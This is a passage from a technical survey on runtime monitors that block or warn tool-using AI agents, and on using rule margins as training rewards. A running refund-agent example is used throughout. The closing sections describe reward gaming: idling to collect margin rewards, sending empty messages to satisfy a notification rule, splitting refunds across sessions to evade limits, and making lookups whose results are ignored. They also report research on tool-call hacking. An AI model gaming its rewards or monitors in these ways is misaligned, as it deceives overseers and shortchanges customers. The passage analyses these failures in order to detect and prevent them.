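Suppose each late notification costs the company $100, and a $4 check by a supervisor prevents 80% of them. The check is worthwhile if more than 5% of alarms are genuine, so it would be worthwhile even at the 15-minute threshold, provided the supervisor can respond in time. Handing the conversation to a person might prevent every late notification but cost $50, so it would be worthwhile only if at least half the alarms were genuine.

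These shares should come from runs in which the monitor recorded alarms without acting on them. Once it intervenes, a prevented violation looks the same in the log as a false alarm. The company can keep measuring by not acting on a random sample of low-stakes alarms. It also needs enough harmless runs, since zero false alarms in 30 such runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

### Margin and probability

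An alarm based on the margin alone can flag the wrong runs, since a small margin doesn't imply a high risk. If it sounds when completed refunds come within $50 of the limit, it will flag an agent that has finished its task with $30 left but not one that has $320 left and a customer waiting for a $400 refund.

Past runs can supply the missing information. Suppose the company finds 200 conversations in which a customer wanted more than the remaining budget, and the agent later broke R1 in 60 of them. In another 800 conversations, less than $50 was left but the customer wanted nothing more, and the agent broke R1 in 4. The estimated risks are 30% and 0.5%. This estimate still depends on the margin, but only in combination with the pending request.

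Such an estimate may become inaccurate when the company changes the model, the prompt or the kinds of customers it serves. The margin needs no past runs, and its meaning stays the same when the model changes. It also shows the size of a violation, whereas a 30% chance of overspending could mean overspending by $5 or by $5,000. A live monitor could reasonably calculate both the estimate and the margin.

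### Learning the risk from past runs

*ProbGuard* estimates the probability of staying safe by building a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no questions about the situation. In a household example, these are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and at least one state is unsafe.

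For the household agents, the system then estimates the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* as

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where n_ij is the number of moves from *i* to *j* in past runs, n_i is the number of moves from *i* to any state, and k_i is the number of next states that the designer considers possible. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has seen it yet. If a state has two possible successors and all 8 recorded moves went to the safe one, the unsafe one still gets a probability of 1/10.

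A refund version might have two working states. In the "calm" state, the customer wants no more than the remaining budget, and in the "pressed" state, the customer wants more. Suppose past runs give these probabilities:

| Current state | Calm next | Pressed next | Finished safely | R1 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Pressed | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% |

Let *a* and *b* be the chances of never breaking R1 from the calm and pressed states. Then

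a = 0.6 + 0.3a + 0.1b and b = 0.3 + 0.5a,

which gives a ≈ 0.97 and b ≈ 0.78. If the monitor intervenes when the chance of staying safe is below 0.9, it does so only in the pressed state.

The weak point is the assumption that earlier events don't matter. A customer asking for a third time is in the same "pressed" state as one asking for the first time. If the agent gives in more easily after repeated requests, 0.78 is too optimistic for the third request. The designer could add "has asked before" to the state description, but that would create more states with fewer examples of each.

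### Warning times and false alarms

*ProbGuard* tested the method on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. The threshold is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so a higher threshold is stricter. The last column is the fall in completed tasks divided by the fall in unsafe runs.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
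|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe behavior, but at least 87% of runs ended neither unsafe nor complete. Warning the agent at the same threshold left more unsafe runs than stopping it, but did better on both measures than stopping at 0.5. Whether the agent was warned or stopped therefore mattered at least as much as the threshold.

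A second experiment used Apollo, a driving system with no language model. It is relevant here because it compared ProbGuard with REDriver, which raises an alarm when a signed margin falls below a threshold. The table gives the average time in seconds from alarm to violation.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, most sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
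| Red light, first case | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Collision, first case | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Red light, second case | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, third case | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, second case | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The long warning times at a threshold of 0.7 aren't very useful, because the false alarm rate on safe drives was 100%, and a monitor that always raises an alarm will raise it early. The false alarm rate fell to 75% at 0.5 and zero at 0.3.

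At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard gave more warning time than REDriver's most sensitive setting in two scenarios, less in three, and the same amount in two. The paper gives no false alarm rate for REDriver, so these results don't show whether a probability or a margin works better as an alarm. One of ProbGuard's alarms gave only 0.01 seconds of warning, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needed for its calculation.

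The paper criticizes REDriver for comparing both speeds and distances to the same threshold. This is the same problem as mixing dollars and days, and a separate threshold for each rule would avoid it.

Each Markov chain came from only 30 runs. By the paper's calculation, being 95% confident that a probability is within 0.1 of its true value takes 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios and at least 530 for the household tasks. Even that many runs would limit only sampling error, and wouldn't help if the designer left an important fact out of the states.

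### Sampling possible futures

The sampling method of Alamdari and colleagues needs no past runs. Their system, TRAC, samples continuations three steps ahead, and if the share that break a rule reaches a threshold, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- Resampling: generate five candidate actions and use the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Reminding: add the unmet part of the rule to the prompt in plain English.
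- Switching: take the action from another copy of the model, which has instructions to follow the rules but not to complete the task.

This works on a new agent, but the sampled futures differ from real ones because the model writes the later steps without receiving new tool results. If a lookup is about to show that the order is 45 days old, so that a refund would break R2, the samples can't contain the order's age unless the model guesses it.

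The samples are also more random than the agent's real actions, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.8 for predictions and 0.2 for actions. If 30% of samples break a rule, the agent's own chance of breaking it may be quite different, so the threshold is best tuned on real runs.

Detecting rare violations takes many samples. If the true risk of a violation is 10%, ten independent samples will include no violation about 35% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation when the risk is 1%, the monitor needs about 300 samples at every step.

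The researchers tested TRAC in the three environments they had used to compare monitors with language-model judges, but gave the agents different tasks, such as delivering five packages or mixing paint. The agents saw the rules at every step, and each method had 40 runs per environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations, and the agents' task rewards stayed about the same.

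That is encouraging, but it's weaker than finding one intervention that always works. The best of three methods will sometimes beat the baseline by chance, and a company has to pick its method before seeing the results. It should test the chosen method again on new tasks.

### What blocking does to the agent

TRAC and ProbGuard use graded probabilities to predict violations of yes-or-no rules. AgentLTL, Agent-C, MENTOR and Ferrando's AgenticRV intervene based on yes-or-no rules alone. AgenticRV checks different aspects of a run with different kinds of monitors, then allows or refuses each request.

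In the AgentLTL experiment, Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models procedures to carry out with artificial arithmetic tools. In the "block and warn" setting, the system blocked a call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the "forced stop" setting, the system also blocked such calls, but ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The table gives average compliance scores and the share of correct answers over 360 runs per model in each setting.

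| Model | Compliance: no intervention | Block and warn | Forced stop | Correct: no intervention | Block and warn | Forced stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
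| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Blocking with a warning raised compliance for five models and lowered it for the two that were initially most compliant. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points, but only because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models got fewer answers right.

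Forced stops lowered accuracy for all seven models. They also lowered compliance for three, since a stopped agent can't complete the rest of a procedure.

Elkoussy and Perez can't yet explain when enforcement helps. One possibility is that they took their rules from a single reference run for each task, so the system may have blocked some harmless alternatives. The agents repeated a blocked call unchanged after only about 2% of blocks.

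Agent-C gave better results on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Before each tool call, a logic solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the system tells the model what went wrong and generates another call. With open models, it can instead regenerate only the part of the call that caused the problem.

With Agent-C, every run obeyed the encoded rules. The table compares these runs with those of unrestricted agents. A task counts as complete only if the agent also obeyed the rules.

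| Model and tasks | Runs obeying the rules, unrestricted | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 17% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |

Obedience was perfect because the system releases only calls that pass the check, so this result doesn't show that the rules captured the whole written policy. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, because they mean that agents often found a permitted way to do the job after a refusal.

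The way the system refuses a call also affects completion. With the smaller Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, regenerating part of a call led to 42% completion, compared with 37% when the system rejected the whole call and prompted the model again. Regenerating part of the call also used 40% fewer output tokens.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent also needs to know what to do next, because it may otherwise keep proposing forbidden calls. In its main example, a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips with no economy seat available. Agents without the paper's system often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

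MENTOR turns the manual into temporal rules and checks on tool-call arguments. It then models the procedure as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results, and uses this game to work out which tools would make compliance impossible and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. If the agent tries to book too early, MENTOR blocks the call and recommends the distance check. In tests across eight domains, Anand and colleagues found that small open models with MENTOR complied better than proprietary models without it.

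Looking ahead would also help the refund agent. Suppose the company already owes the customer $400 for a recalled product. Refunding $180 for order A is within the limit but leaves only $320, so the agent can no longer pay the $400 without breaking R1. MENTOR's game covers which tools an agent calls, while a separate check covers each call's arguments, so MENTOR might miss this conflict between amounts. A margin monitor could reserve the $400 first. The refund of A would then have a projected margin of 500 − 400 − 180 = −$80, and the monitor could prompt a supervisor to decide which payment should come first.

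### Stopping in the middle of a transaction

A block can cause harm when the agent has already done something irreversible. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure partway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Their arithmetic tools had no lasting effects, so their experiment couldn't measure this harm.

Suppose a customer exchanges a jacket. The agent cancels the original order, but the monitor then blocks the replacement because it exceeds a spending limit, so the customer has neither jacket. In the refund run, stopping the agent at minute 30 for requesting the refund of C would leave two refunds paid and the customer uninformed. R3 would then fail because of the monitor's intervention, unless someone else sent the notification.

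The monitor can reduce this risk by checking the whole plan before the first irreversible step. If the agent declares at the start that it will refund $180, $290 and $90, the plan's projected margin is −$60, and the monitor can flag the plan before any money goes out. The monitor should also keep allowing calls that complete or undo earlier ones, such as the notification. If it has to stop the run, it should give a person a list of completed and outstanding steps.

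### Delay

ProbGuard took an average of 430 milliseconds to calculate each household probability. Calculating the probabilities for all states in advance cut this to at most 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states, which is short compared with a language model's response time.

The other methods can add more delay. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary customer-service tasks averaged 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without restrictions. If TRAC sampled ten continuations of three steps each, the model would generate 30 extra steps for every real one, although it could generate the continuations in parallel.

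R1's projected margin takes one addition and one subtraction, so most of the delay in a graded monitor would come from database queries, labelling and human approvals. If an approval takes a long time, the check can be out of date before the action runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* assumes that no other process changes the data its rules depend on, but a company may have several agents serving the same customer. If $320 of a $500 refund limit is left and two agents each request a $200 refund, both can pass the check and bring the total to $580. The monitor can prevent this by reserving the first $200 as soon as it starts checking that request and releasing it if the payment doesn't go through. The second request then has a projected margin of −$80.

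## Using margins as training rewards

Blocking calls and reserving money keep an agent within its limits only while the monitor is running. Training could make the agent itself come close to breaking rules less often. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times, a program scores its actions with numerical rewards, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, and the sum of its rewards over a run is its return. Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

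Margins are attractive as rewards because an untrained agent can learn very little from yes-or-no verdicts. If the agent notifies customers two hours late in one run and five minutes late in another, both runs break R3, so a yes-or-no reward would be zero for each. The time margins are −120 and −5 minutes, so a reward based on them would be higher for the second run.

The experiments with margins described below used robots and simulated control tasks. Training a tool-using language model on signed margins is still a proposal.

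### One score for a whole run

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used the margin of the whole run as a single reward at the end. Their formulas included both the task and the safety rules. For a simulated arm with three joints, one formula required the tip of the arm to reach a goal, stay there, and never enter either of two obstacles. A run that avoided the obstacles by staying still would get a negative margin because it never reached the goal.

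They compared this reward with two they wrote by hand. One gave fixed values, such as 5 at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of the distances to the goal and the obstacles. After they tuned its weights, the distance reward worked about as well as the margin. On a harder task, where the tip had to visit three goals in a fixed order, the margin worked considerably better, and the agent learned nothing useful from the fixed values.

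These comparisons favor the margin somewhat, because Li and colleagues also used it to score the trained agents. Their test on a physical robot avoids this bias. The robot had to put a piece of bread into a toaster, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. After training on the margin, the robot succeeded in all ten trials. When trained on a hand-written reward, it never learned when to open the gripper.

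The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so the researchers had to rescale its margin to match the others. Otherwise, the agent might have tried to satisfy only one condition. A company would have the same problem if it rewarded an agent by the smaller of two margins, one in dollars and the other in days.

Li and colleagues regard the minimum as helpful because it focuses training on the condition that is currently worst. If four rules have margins of −0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, raising the first by 0.1 raises the minimum by 0.1. If all four are at −0.4, however, the shadowing problem returns, and improving only one of them does not raise the minimum. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that a score which is smooth at such a point, treats all the rules alike and is idempotent would rise by a quarter of any small improvement in one rule's margin. They also warn that giving too much credit for partial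 improvements can trap training in a poor solution.

With a single reward at the end, the algorithm also has to infer which actions earned it. If an agent makes 40 tool calls and ends with −1 on R4, the reward doesn't show which refund lacked a lookup. Rewards at each step would give more guidance but are harder to define.

### Why a reward at each step needs a memory

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the next reward depends only on the current state and action. Margins often break this assumption. Suppose an agent is about to refund a 5-day-old order. In one run, the oldest order it has already refunded was 7 days old, and in another it was 29 days old. After the new refund, the margin on R2 is 23 days in the first run and 1 day in the second, so an algorithm given only the current order can't learn to predict which margin will follow.

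One solution is to give the agent its whole history. A language-model agent usually has the earlier conversation in its input, so it may need less help than a robot that observes only its current position. But a long history is hard to learn from, and a rule usually depends on only a few facts in it. Researchers have built several kinds of memory that store just those facts.

| Memory | What it stores | Example for the refund agent |
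|---|---|---|
| Register | A running minimum or maximum | The smallest R2 margin so far |
| Reward machine | The current stage of the task | Whether the agent has looked up order B |
| Timed automaton | The current stage and one or more clocks | Minutes since each refund that the customer hasn't heard about |

Adding this memory to the state restores the Markov property, so standard algorithms can be used again.

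### Quantitative reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors use registers. At each step, they multiply each formula's current degree of truth, from 0 to 1, by a weight the designer chose. The reward is the sum of these products, unless the agent has broken a safety rule.

The researchers compared these graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors and hand-written rewards on 12 simulated tasks. They measured how much of the task the agent had completed at the end of each attempt and averaged this over all of training, so the score reflects both how quickly the agent learned and how good it became. The table shows seven of the tasks.

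| Task | Hand-written reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Mountain Car (climb a steep hill) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
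| Conveyor Belt (save a vase from falling) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitors outperformed the yes-or-no monitors on 11 of the 12 tasks, but the hand-written rewards outperformed the graded monitors on nine. Graded monitors may still save work when nobody has a good hand-written reward.

The large difference on Acrobot overstates the benefit of grading. The graded version also rewarded upward speed, which the arm needs to swing up, and it gave reaching the goal a weight of 50 instead of 10. On Pendulum, both versions used the same formulas, but the yes-or-no version counted the pendulum as upright only when it was exactly vertical. A tolerance of a few degrees might have closed much of the gap. On Cartpole, both versions used the same formulas and weights, and the yes-or-no version had reasonable tolerances. Grading added only 2.4 percentage points there.

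The graded monitor did worse on only one task, Frozen Lake. Both monitors used yes-or-no conditions on that task, so something other than distances must have caused the difference.

Adalat and Belardinelli explain why distances can mislead. On a grid with obstacles, a square can be close to the goal in a straight line but far from it by any open route, or it can be right beside a hole. A reward based on distance then encourages the agent to explore areas that lead nowhere. On Cliff Walking, where the agent has to get past dangerous squares to reach a goal, they found that distances gave no advantage over yes-or-no conditions, so they used the latter for both monitors.

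Tool-using agents can meet similar dead ends. Suppose an agent has to correct an invoice with five wrong lines, and its reward is the number of correct lines. If the billing system locks one of the lines, the agent has to cancel the invoice and issue a new one. Editing the unlocked lines raises the reward to four but no further, while cancelling resets it to zero. A better measure would count the steps left on a route that works, but this requires knowing the route.

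### Margins as triggers for fixed rewards

A reward machine divides a task into stages and gives rewards as the agent moves between them or stays in one. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use margins to decide when the machine changes stage, but the rewards are fixed numbers. Because the run is unfinished, the machine uses the interval of margins the run could still end with. A reward machine for refunds might move to a "nearly spent" stage as soon as the highest possible R1 margin falls below $50.

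In the first experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents trained with the reward machine averaged 27 steps per attempt, compared with 926 for agents trained on the environment's own reward. On a 7-by-7 grid, the two groups barely differed. The machine also gave the agent its current stage, and having a key is a yes-or-no event. The result is therefore good evidence for dividing a long task into stages, but not for using margins as rewards.

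Their second experiment shows how a reward at each step can leave an agent stuck. A cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some trained agents stayed on the left and kept collecting 2 per step. They earned about 800 per attempt, compared with about 3,000 for agents that went on to B.

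Gómez Ruiz and colleagues fixed this with another temporal rule, which ended the attempt if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs produced agents that earned about 3,000. The rule worked because the designers had noticed how the agent was getting stuck and could describe it.

They also recommend using formulas with short time windows for rewards and those with long windows for evaluation. In a driving simulation, the formulas that triggered rewards covered at most 10 steps, while the evaluation formulas covered 100. The margin of a formula with a long window often provides little information until the attempt is nearly over, so it is a poor guide before then.

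### Timed automata for deadlines

Registers and simple reward machines don't keep track of several deadlines at once. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) handles overlapping deadlines with an automaton that has a clock and can copy itself. For R3, each refund would create a copy with its clock at zero. The copy succeeds if a notification arrives within 60 minutes and fails otherwise, while the original keeps monitoring for more refunds. At minute 30 of the refund run, there would be two copies, with clocks at 25 and 10 minutes.

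The reward depends on how many of these copies are in an acceptable state. The margin affects that number indirectly, because the method treats each reading as if it contained random noise when it evaluates a condition such as "the position is between 3 and 5". In the paper's worked example, a position exactly on the boundary counts as 50% likely to satisfy the condition, a position 0.1 inside counts as 60% likely, and anything at least 0.5 inside counts as certain. The agent therefore has a reason to move away from the boundary, but no reason to go further than 0.5 inside it.

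Bozkurt and colleagues chose not to maximize the average margin because a few very large margins could make up for frequent violations. Suppose one refund agent always stays within its limit with $20 to spare. Another has $200 to spare in half its runs and overspends by $100 in the other half. A company would prefer the first agent, but the second has the higher average margin, $50.

The tests used five simulated environments, including a cart with a pole, several robot arms and a robotic hand. The agent had to reach a region on one side and then one on the other, without going too far in either direction. A harder version required it to return to the center within 30 steps of visiting either region. The competing agents received the margin as a reward at each step. Some also received the last 5, 50 or 500 readings, while others used a neural network with its own memory.

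On the easier version, the new method satisfied the rules more often than its competitors in four of the five environments. On the harder version, the competitors did much worse than before, while the new method satisfied the rules in all or nearly all attempts. This suggests that clocks help with deadlines, but the competing agents differed in both reward and memory, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

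When the researchers replaced the graded conditions with yes-or-no conditions, agents satisfied the rules about as often but usually with smaller margins. Grading near the boundary can therefore lead agents to keep larger margins, at least in these simulations.

The paper proves that a policy with the highest possible expected return satisfies the rule with probability 1, but the proof gives no such guarantee for policies with slightly lower expected returns. The memory is also limited. In the experiments it could hold 50 entries, and when it was full, the method treated any further deadline as already missed.

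### Fine-tuning a language model on compliance

Elkoussy and Perez did train a tool-using language model on temporal rules, but their reward is based mainly on the compliance score, not on a margin. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimization. This algorithm samples several attempts at the same task, 16 in their case, and makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward for each attempt was

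0.5 × C + 0.25 × A + 0.25 × e^(−d).

Here C is the compliance score and *d* is the edit distance to a reference run. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. The 0.1 rewards the model for learning the format before it can solve the tasks.

If a correct outcome counts as a correct answer, the same formula would give the refund run 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.092 = 0.72. The missing lookup lowers both the first and the last term. A run that obeys all four rules but looks up B before A would earn 0.84, because the last term still counts one edit.

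The training set had 300 examples based on 15 short procedures, which used four arithmetic tools. The researchers added an extra call to the beginning or end of some examples, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorizing fixed sequences. They then tested the model on new tasks.

| Test tasks | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
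| Trained procedures with new numbers (83) | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| The same, some with extra calls (100) | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Two procedures left out of training (39) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Trained procedures with new tool names (39) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Full benchmark of longer procedures (360) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The gains with unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggest that the model learned something general about following instructions in order. It also became much more efficient on the full benchmark, where its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The original model often cycled through the tools without making progress.

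The evidence for general skill is fairly limited. The tests on new procedures and new tool names had only 39 tasks each. The full benchmark had only one procedure with no counterpart in training, and accuracy on it rose from 13% to 47%. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model, and all the tools did simple arithmetic, so larger models and real customer-service tools might give different results. They also trained the model with all three parts of the reward together, so these scores don't show how much the compliance score contributed.

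One procedure, which combined nested loops with branching, stayed at 0% after training. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the reward can't guide a model that doesn't produce even part of a correct run. The training algorithm makes this worse. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them.

Because a compliance score ignores how narrowly an agent kept a rule, training on it could also reduce violations without reducing narrow escapes.

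### How a margin reward can favor doing nothing

The obvious alternative is to pay the agent its margin at each step, but this can reward it for avoiding its job. Start the refund run just after the lookup of order A. The agent has three actions left, which are refunding A, refunding B and notifying the customer. Suppose that before each action it earns the current R1 margin, divided by the $500 limit. By the time it finishes, it has earned

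1 + 0.64 + 0.06 = 1.70.

An agent that sends ten pointless messages and refunds nothing earns 1 each time, for a total of 10.

A reward for finishing helps only if it exceeds 8.30, or 48.30 if the agent could idle for 50 steps. With a finishing reward of 5, the working agent earns 6.70 and the idle one still earns 10.

Idling gives the refund agent the most reward, so better training would only make it idle more reliably. The cart that stayed on the left had a different problem, because it would have received more reward by moving to region B, but training had not found that solution.

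The Acrobot reward has a similar weakness. Reaching the goal height ends the attempt, and the agent receives 50 for height on that step. If the arm has only reached 90% of that height, the register keeps this maximum and the agent receives 45 at every step until time runs out, minus a time penalty of only 1 per step. The average completion of 94.8% doesn't show whether any agents exploited this by stopping short of the goal.

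### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Adalat and Belardinelli describe a form of it, from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

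With no discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is just the change in potential. Over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain in the total. If the designer sets the potential to zero whenever a run ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for all runs that start in the same state, whatever the agent does, so it can't change the ranking of policies. With discounting, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is also −Φ(s₀) if the final potential is zero.

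Suppose the potential is the R1 margin divided by $500, and zero at the end of the run. The working agent gets extra rewards of −0.36, −0.58 and −0.06, which add up to −1. The idle agent gets nine extra rewards of zero and then −1 when its run ends. With a finishing reward of 5, the totals are as follows.

| Reward | Finish the task | Idle for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing reward only | 5 | 0 |
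| Finishing reward plus the margin at each step | 6.70 | 10 |
| Finishing reward plus shaping | 4 | −1 |

The designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of every run, whether the run finishes or hits the step limit. If the potential kept its last value instead, shaping would add 0.06 − 1 = −0.94 to the working agent's total and nothing to the idle agent's. The potential also has to depend on the current state, so a designer who uses the smallest margin so far has to include the register in the state.

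Shaping with the R1 margin is safe but doesn't help much here, because it penalizes each refund as it happens. A better potential would measure progress. If Φ is the share of the three actions completed, and zero at the end, the working agent gets shaping rewards of +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. These sum to zero, the same as for an idle agent. The first two encourage the agent to continue, and the reward for finishing is larger than the final penalty.

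### Making wider margins part of the goal

Shaping never changes the ranking of policies, so it can't make an agent prefer wider margins. Suppose an agent can resolve a complaint in two ways, one that leaves $30 of the budget and another that leaves $130. If both earn the same reward for finishing, shaping adds −1 to each and the agent has no reason to choose the second. A designer who wants wider margins has to include them in the objective or in a constraint.

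One option is to add a bonus at the end of the run, equal to a weight *w* times the final margin. With a finishing reward of 5, the working agent earns 5 + 0.06*w* and the idle agent earns *w*, so finishing is better only if *w* is below about 5.3. Capping the bonus allows a wider range of weights. If the bonus stops growing at a margin of 0.2, the idle agent gets at most 0.2*w*, and finishing remains better until *w* reaches about 36. The noise method of Bozkurt and colleagues similarly gives no extra credit for being far from the boundary.

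The other option is to maximize completed tasks while requiring, for example, that at most 5% of runs end with an R1 margin below 0.1. The company then doesn't have to decide how many completed tasks a wider margin is worth. A few very wide margins also can't make up for many narrow ones, as they can in an average. But the company still has to choose the 5% and the 0.1, and estimate during training how often runs end with a margin below 0.1.

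Neither option makes sense for every rule. If both refunds in the refund run are legitimate, the agent can widen its R1 margin only by withholding money that the company owes. It can widen its R2 margin only by refusing customers whose orders are old but still eligible, because it can't make an order newer. R3 is a better candidate because an agent can often notify customers sooner without giving up anything else, as long as the logged event is a message that actually tells them about their refund.

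## How agents could game a margin and how to test for it

Suppose the company rewards its refund agent for a wide margin on R3, and the labelling function counts any message after a refund as a notification. The agent could send "There is an update on your account" one minute after every refund. R3's margin would rise from 13 minutes to 59, although the customers would learn nothing about their refunds.

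An agent games a margin when it raises the measured value, intentionally or not, without improving the safety the margin was meant to track. Training reinforces whatever earned more reward, so a gap between a rule and its purpose can be enough to cause gaming. Deliberately hiding actions from a monitor is a separate problem that needs other methods.

### Six ways to raise a margin

An agent can keep many rules by doing nothing, as the idle refund agent did with R1.

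The grounding rule that Elkoussy and Perez tested has a similar loophole, because refusals satisfy it. A stricter prompt raised the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of its answers were both grounded and correct. The models were following a prompt and hadn't been trained on the rule, so the result shows that the loophole exists but not that agents learn to use it.

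One fix is to count a margin only when the run triggers the rule, and to reward the correct outcome separately. The tasks should include both refunds the agent should make and refunds it should refuse, such as one for an order that is 45 days old. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for models that write formal specifications of programs. A trivially true specification earns zero, because it could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification.

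Agents can also split their activity across scopes. If R1 applies to each session, an agent can pay the same customer $470 in each of two sessions and stay $30 under the limit both times, although the customer receives $940 in total. Splitting raises the score even when the total is within the limit. For example, paying $470 as $235 in each of two sessions raises the normalized margin from 0.06 to 0.53. The agent would only have to end the first conversation early and ask the customer to come back.

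The fix is to apply the limit to each customer's total over a rolling period, calculated from the payment records. The two $470 sessions would then have a margin of −$440. The total should also include payments made through other tools or by other agents working on the same case.

R4 requires a lookup before a refund, but an agent can satisfy it by making the lookup and ignoring the result. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and describes it in research agents trained to produce well-formatted tool calls and correct answers. One agent, trained with an expanded set of search tools, made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages, though it may still have used what it found. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the text of tool results with the word "content", and the agent often carried on as if it had found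 evidence.

Ma and colleagues address this by corrupting evidence during training. Their agent has to state whether the last tool results were helpful and cite the passages it relied on. The training program replaces those passages with unrelated text and measures the drop in the agent's probability of calling the results helpful. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.6, and no change gives no reward. An agent could still learn to call the corrupted evidence unhelpful without changing its answer. For a refund agent, it would be better to test the decision directly by changing order B's age in the lookup result from 20 to 45 days and checking whether the agent still issues the refund.

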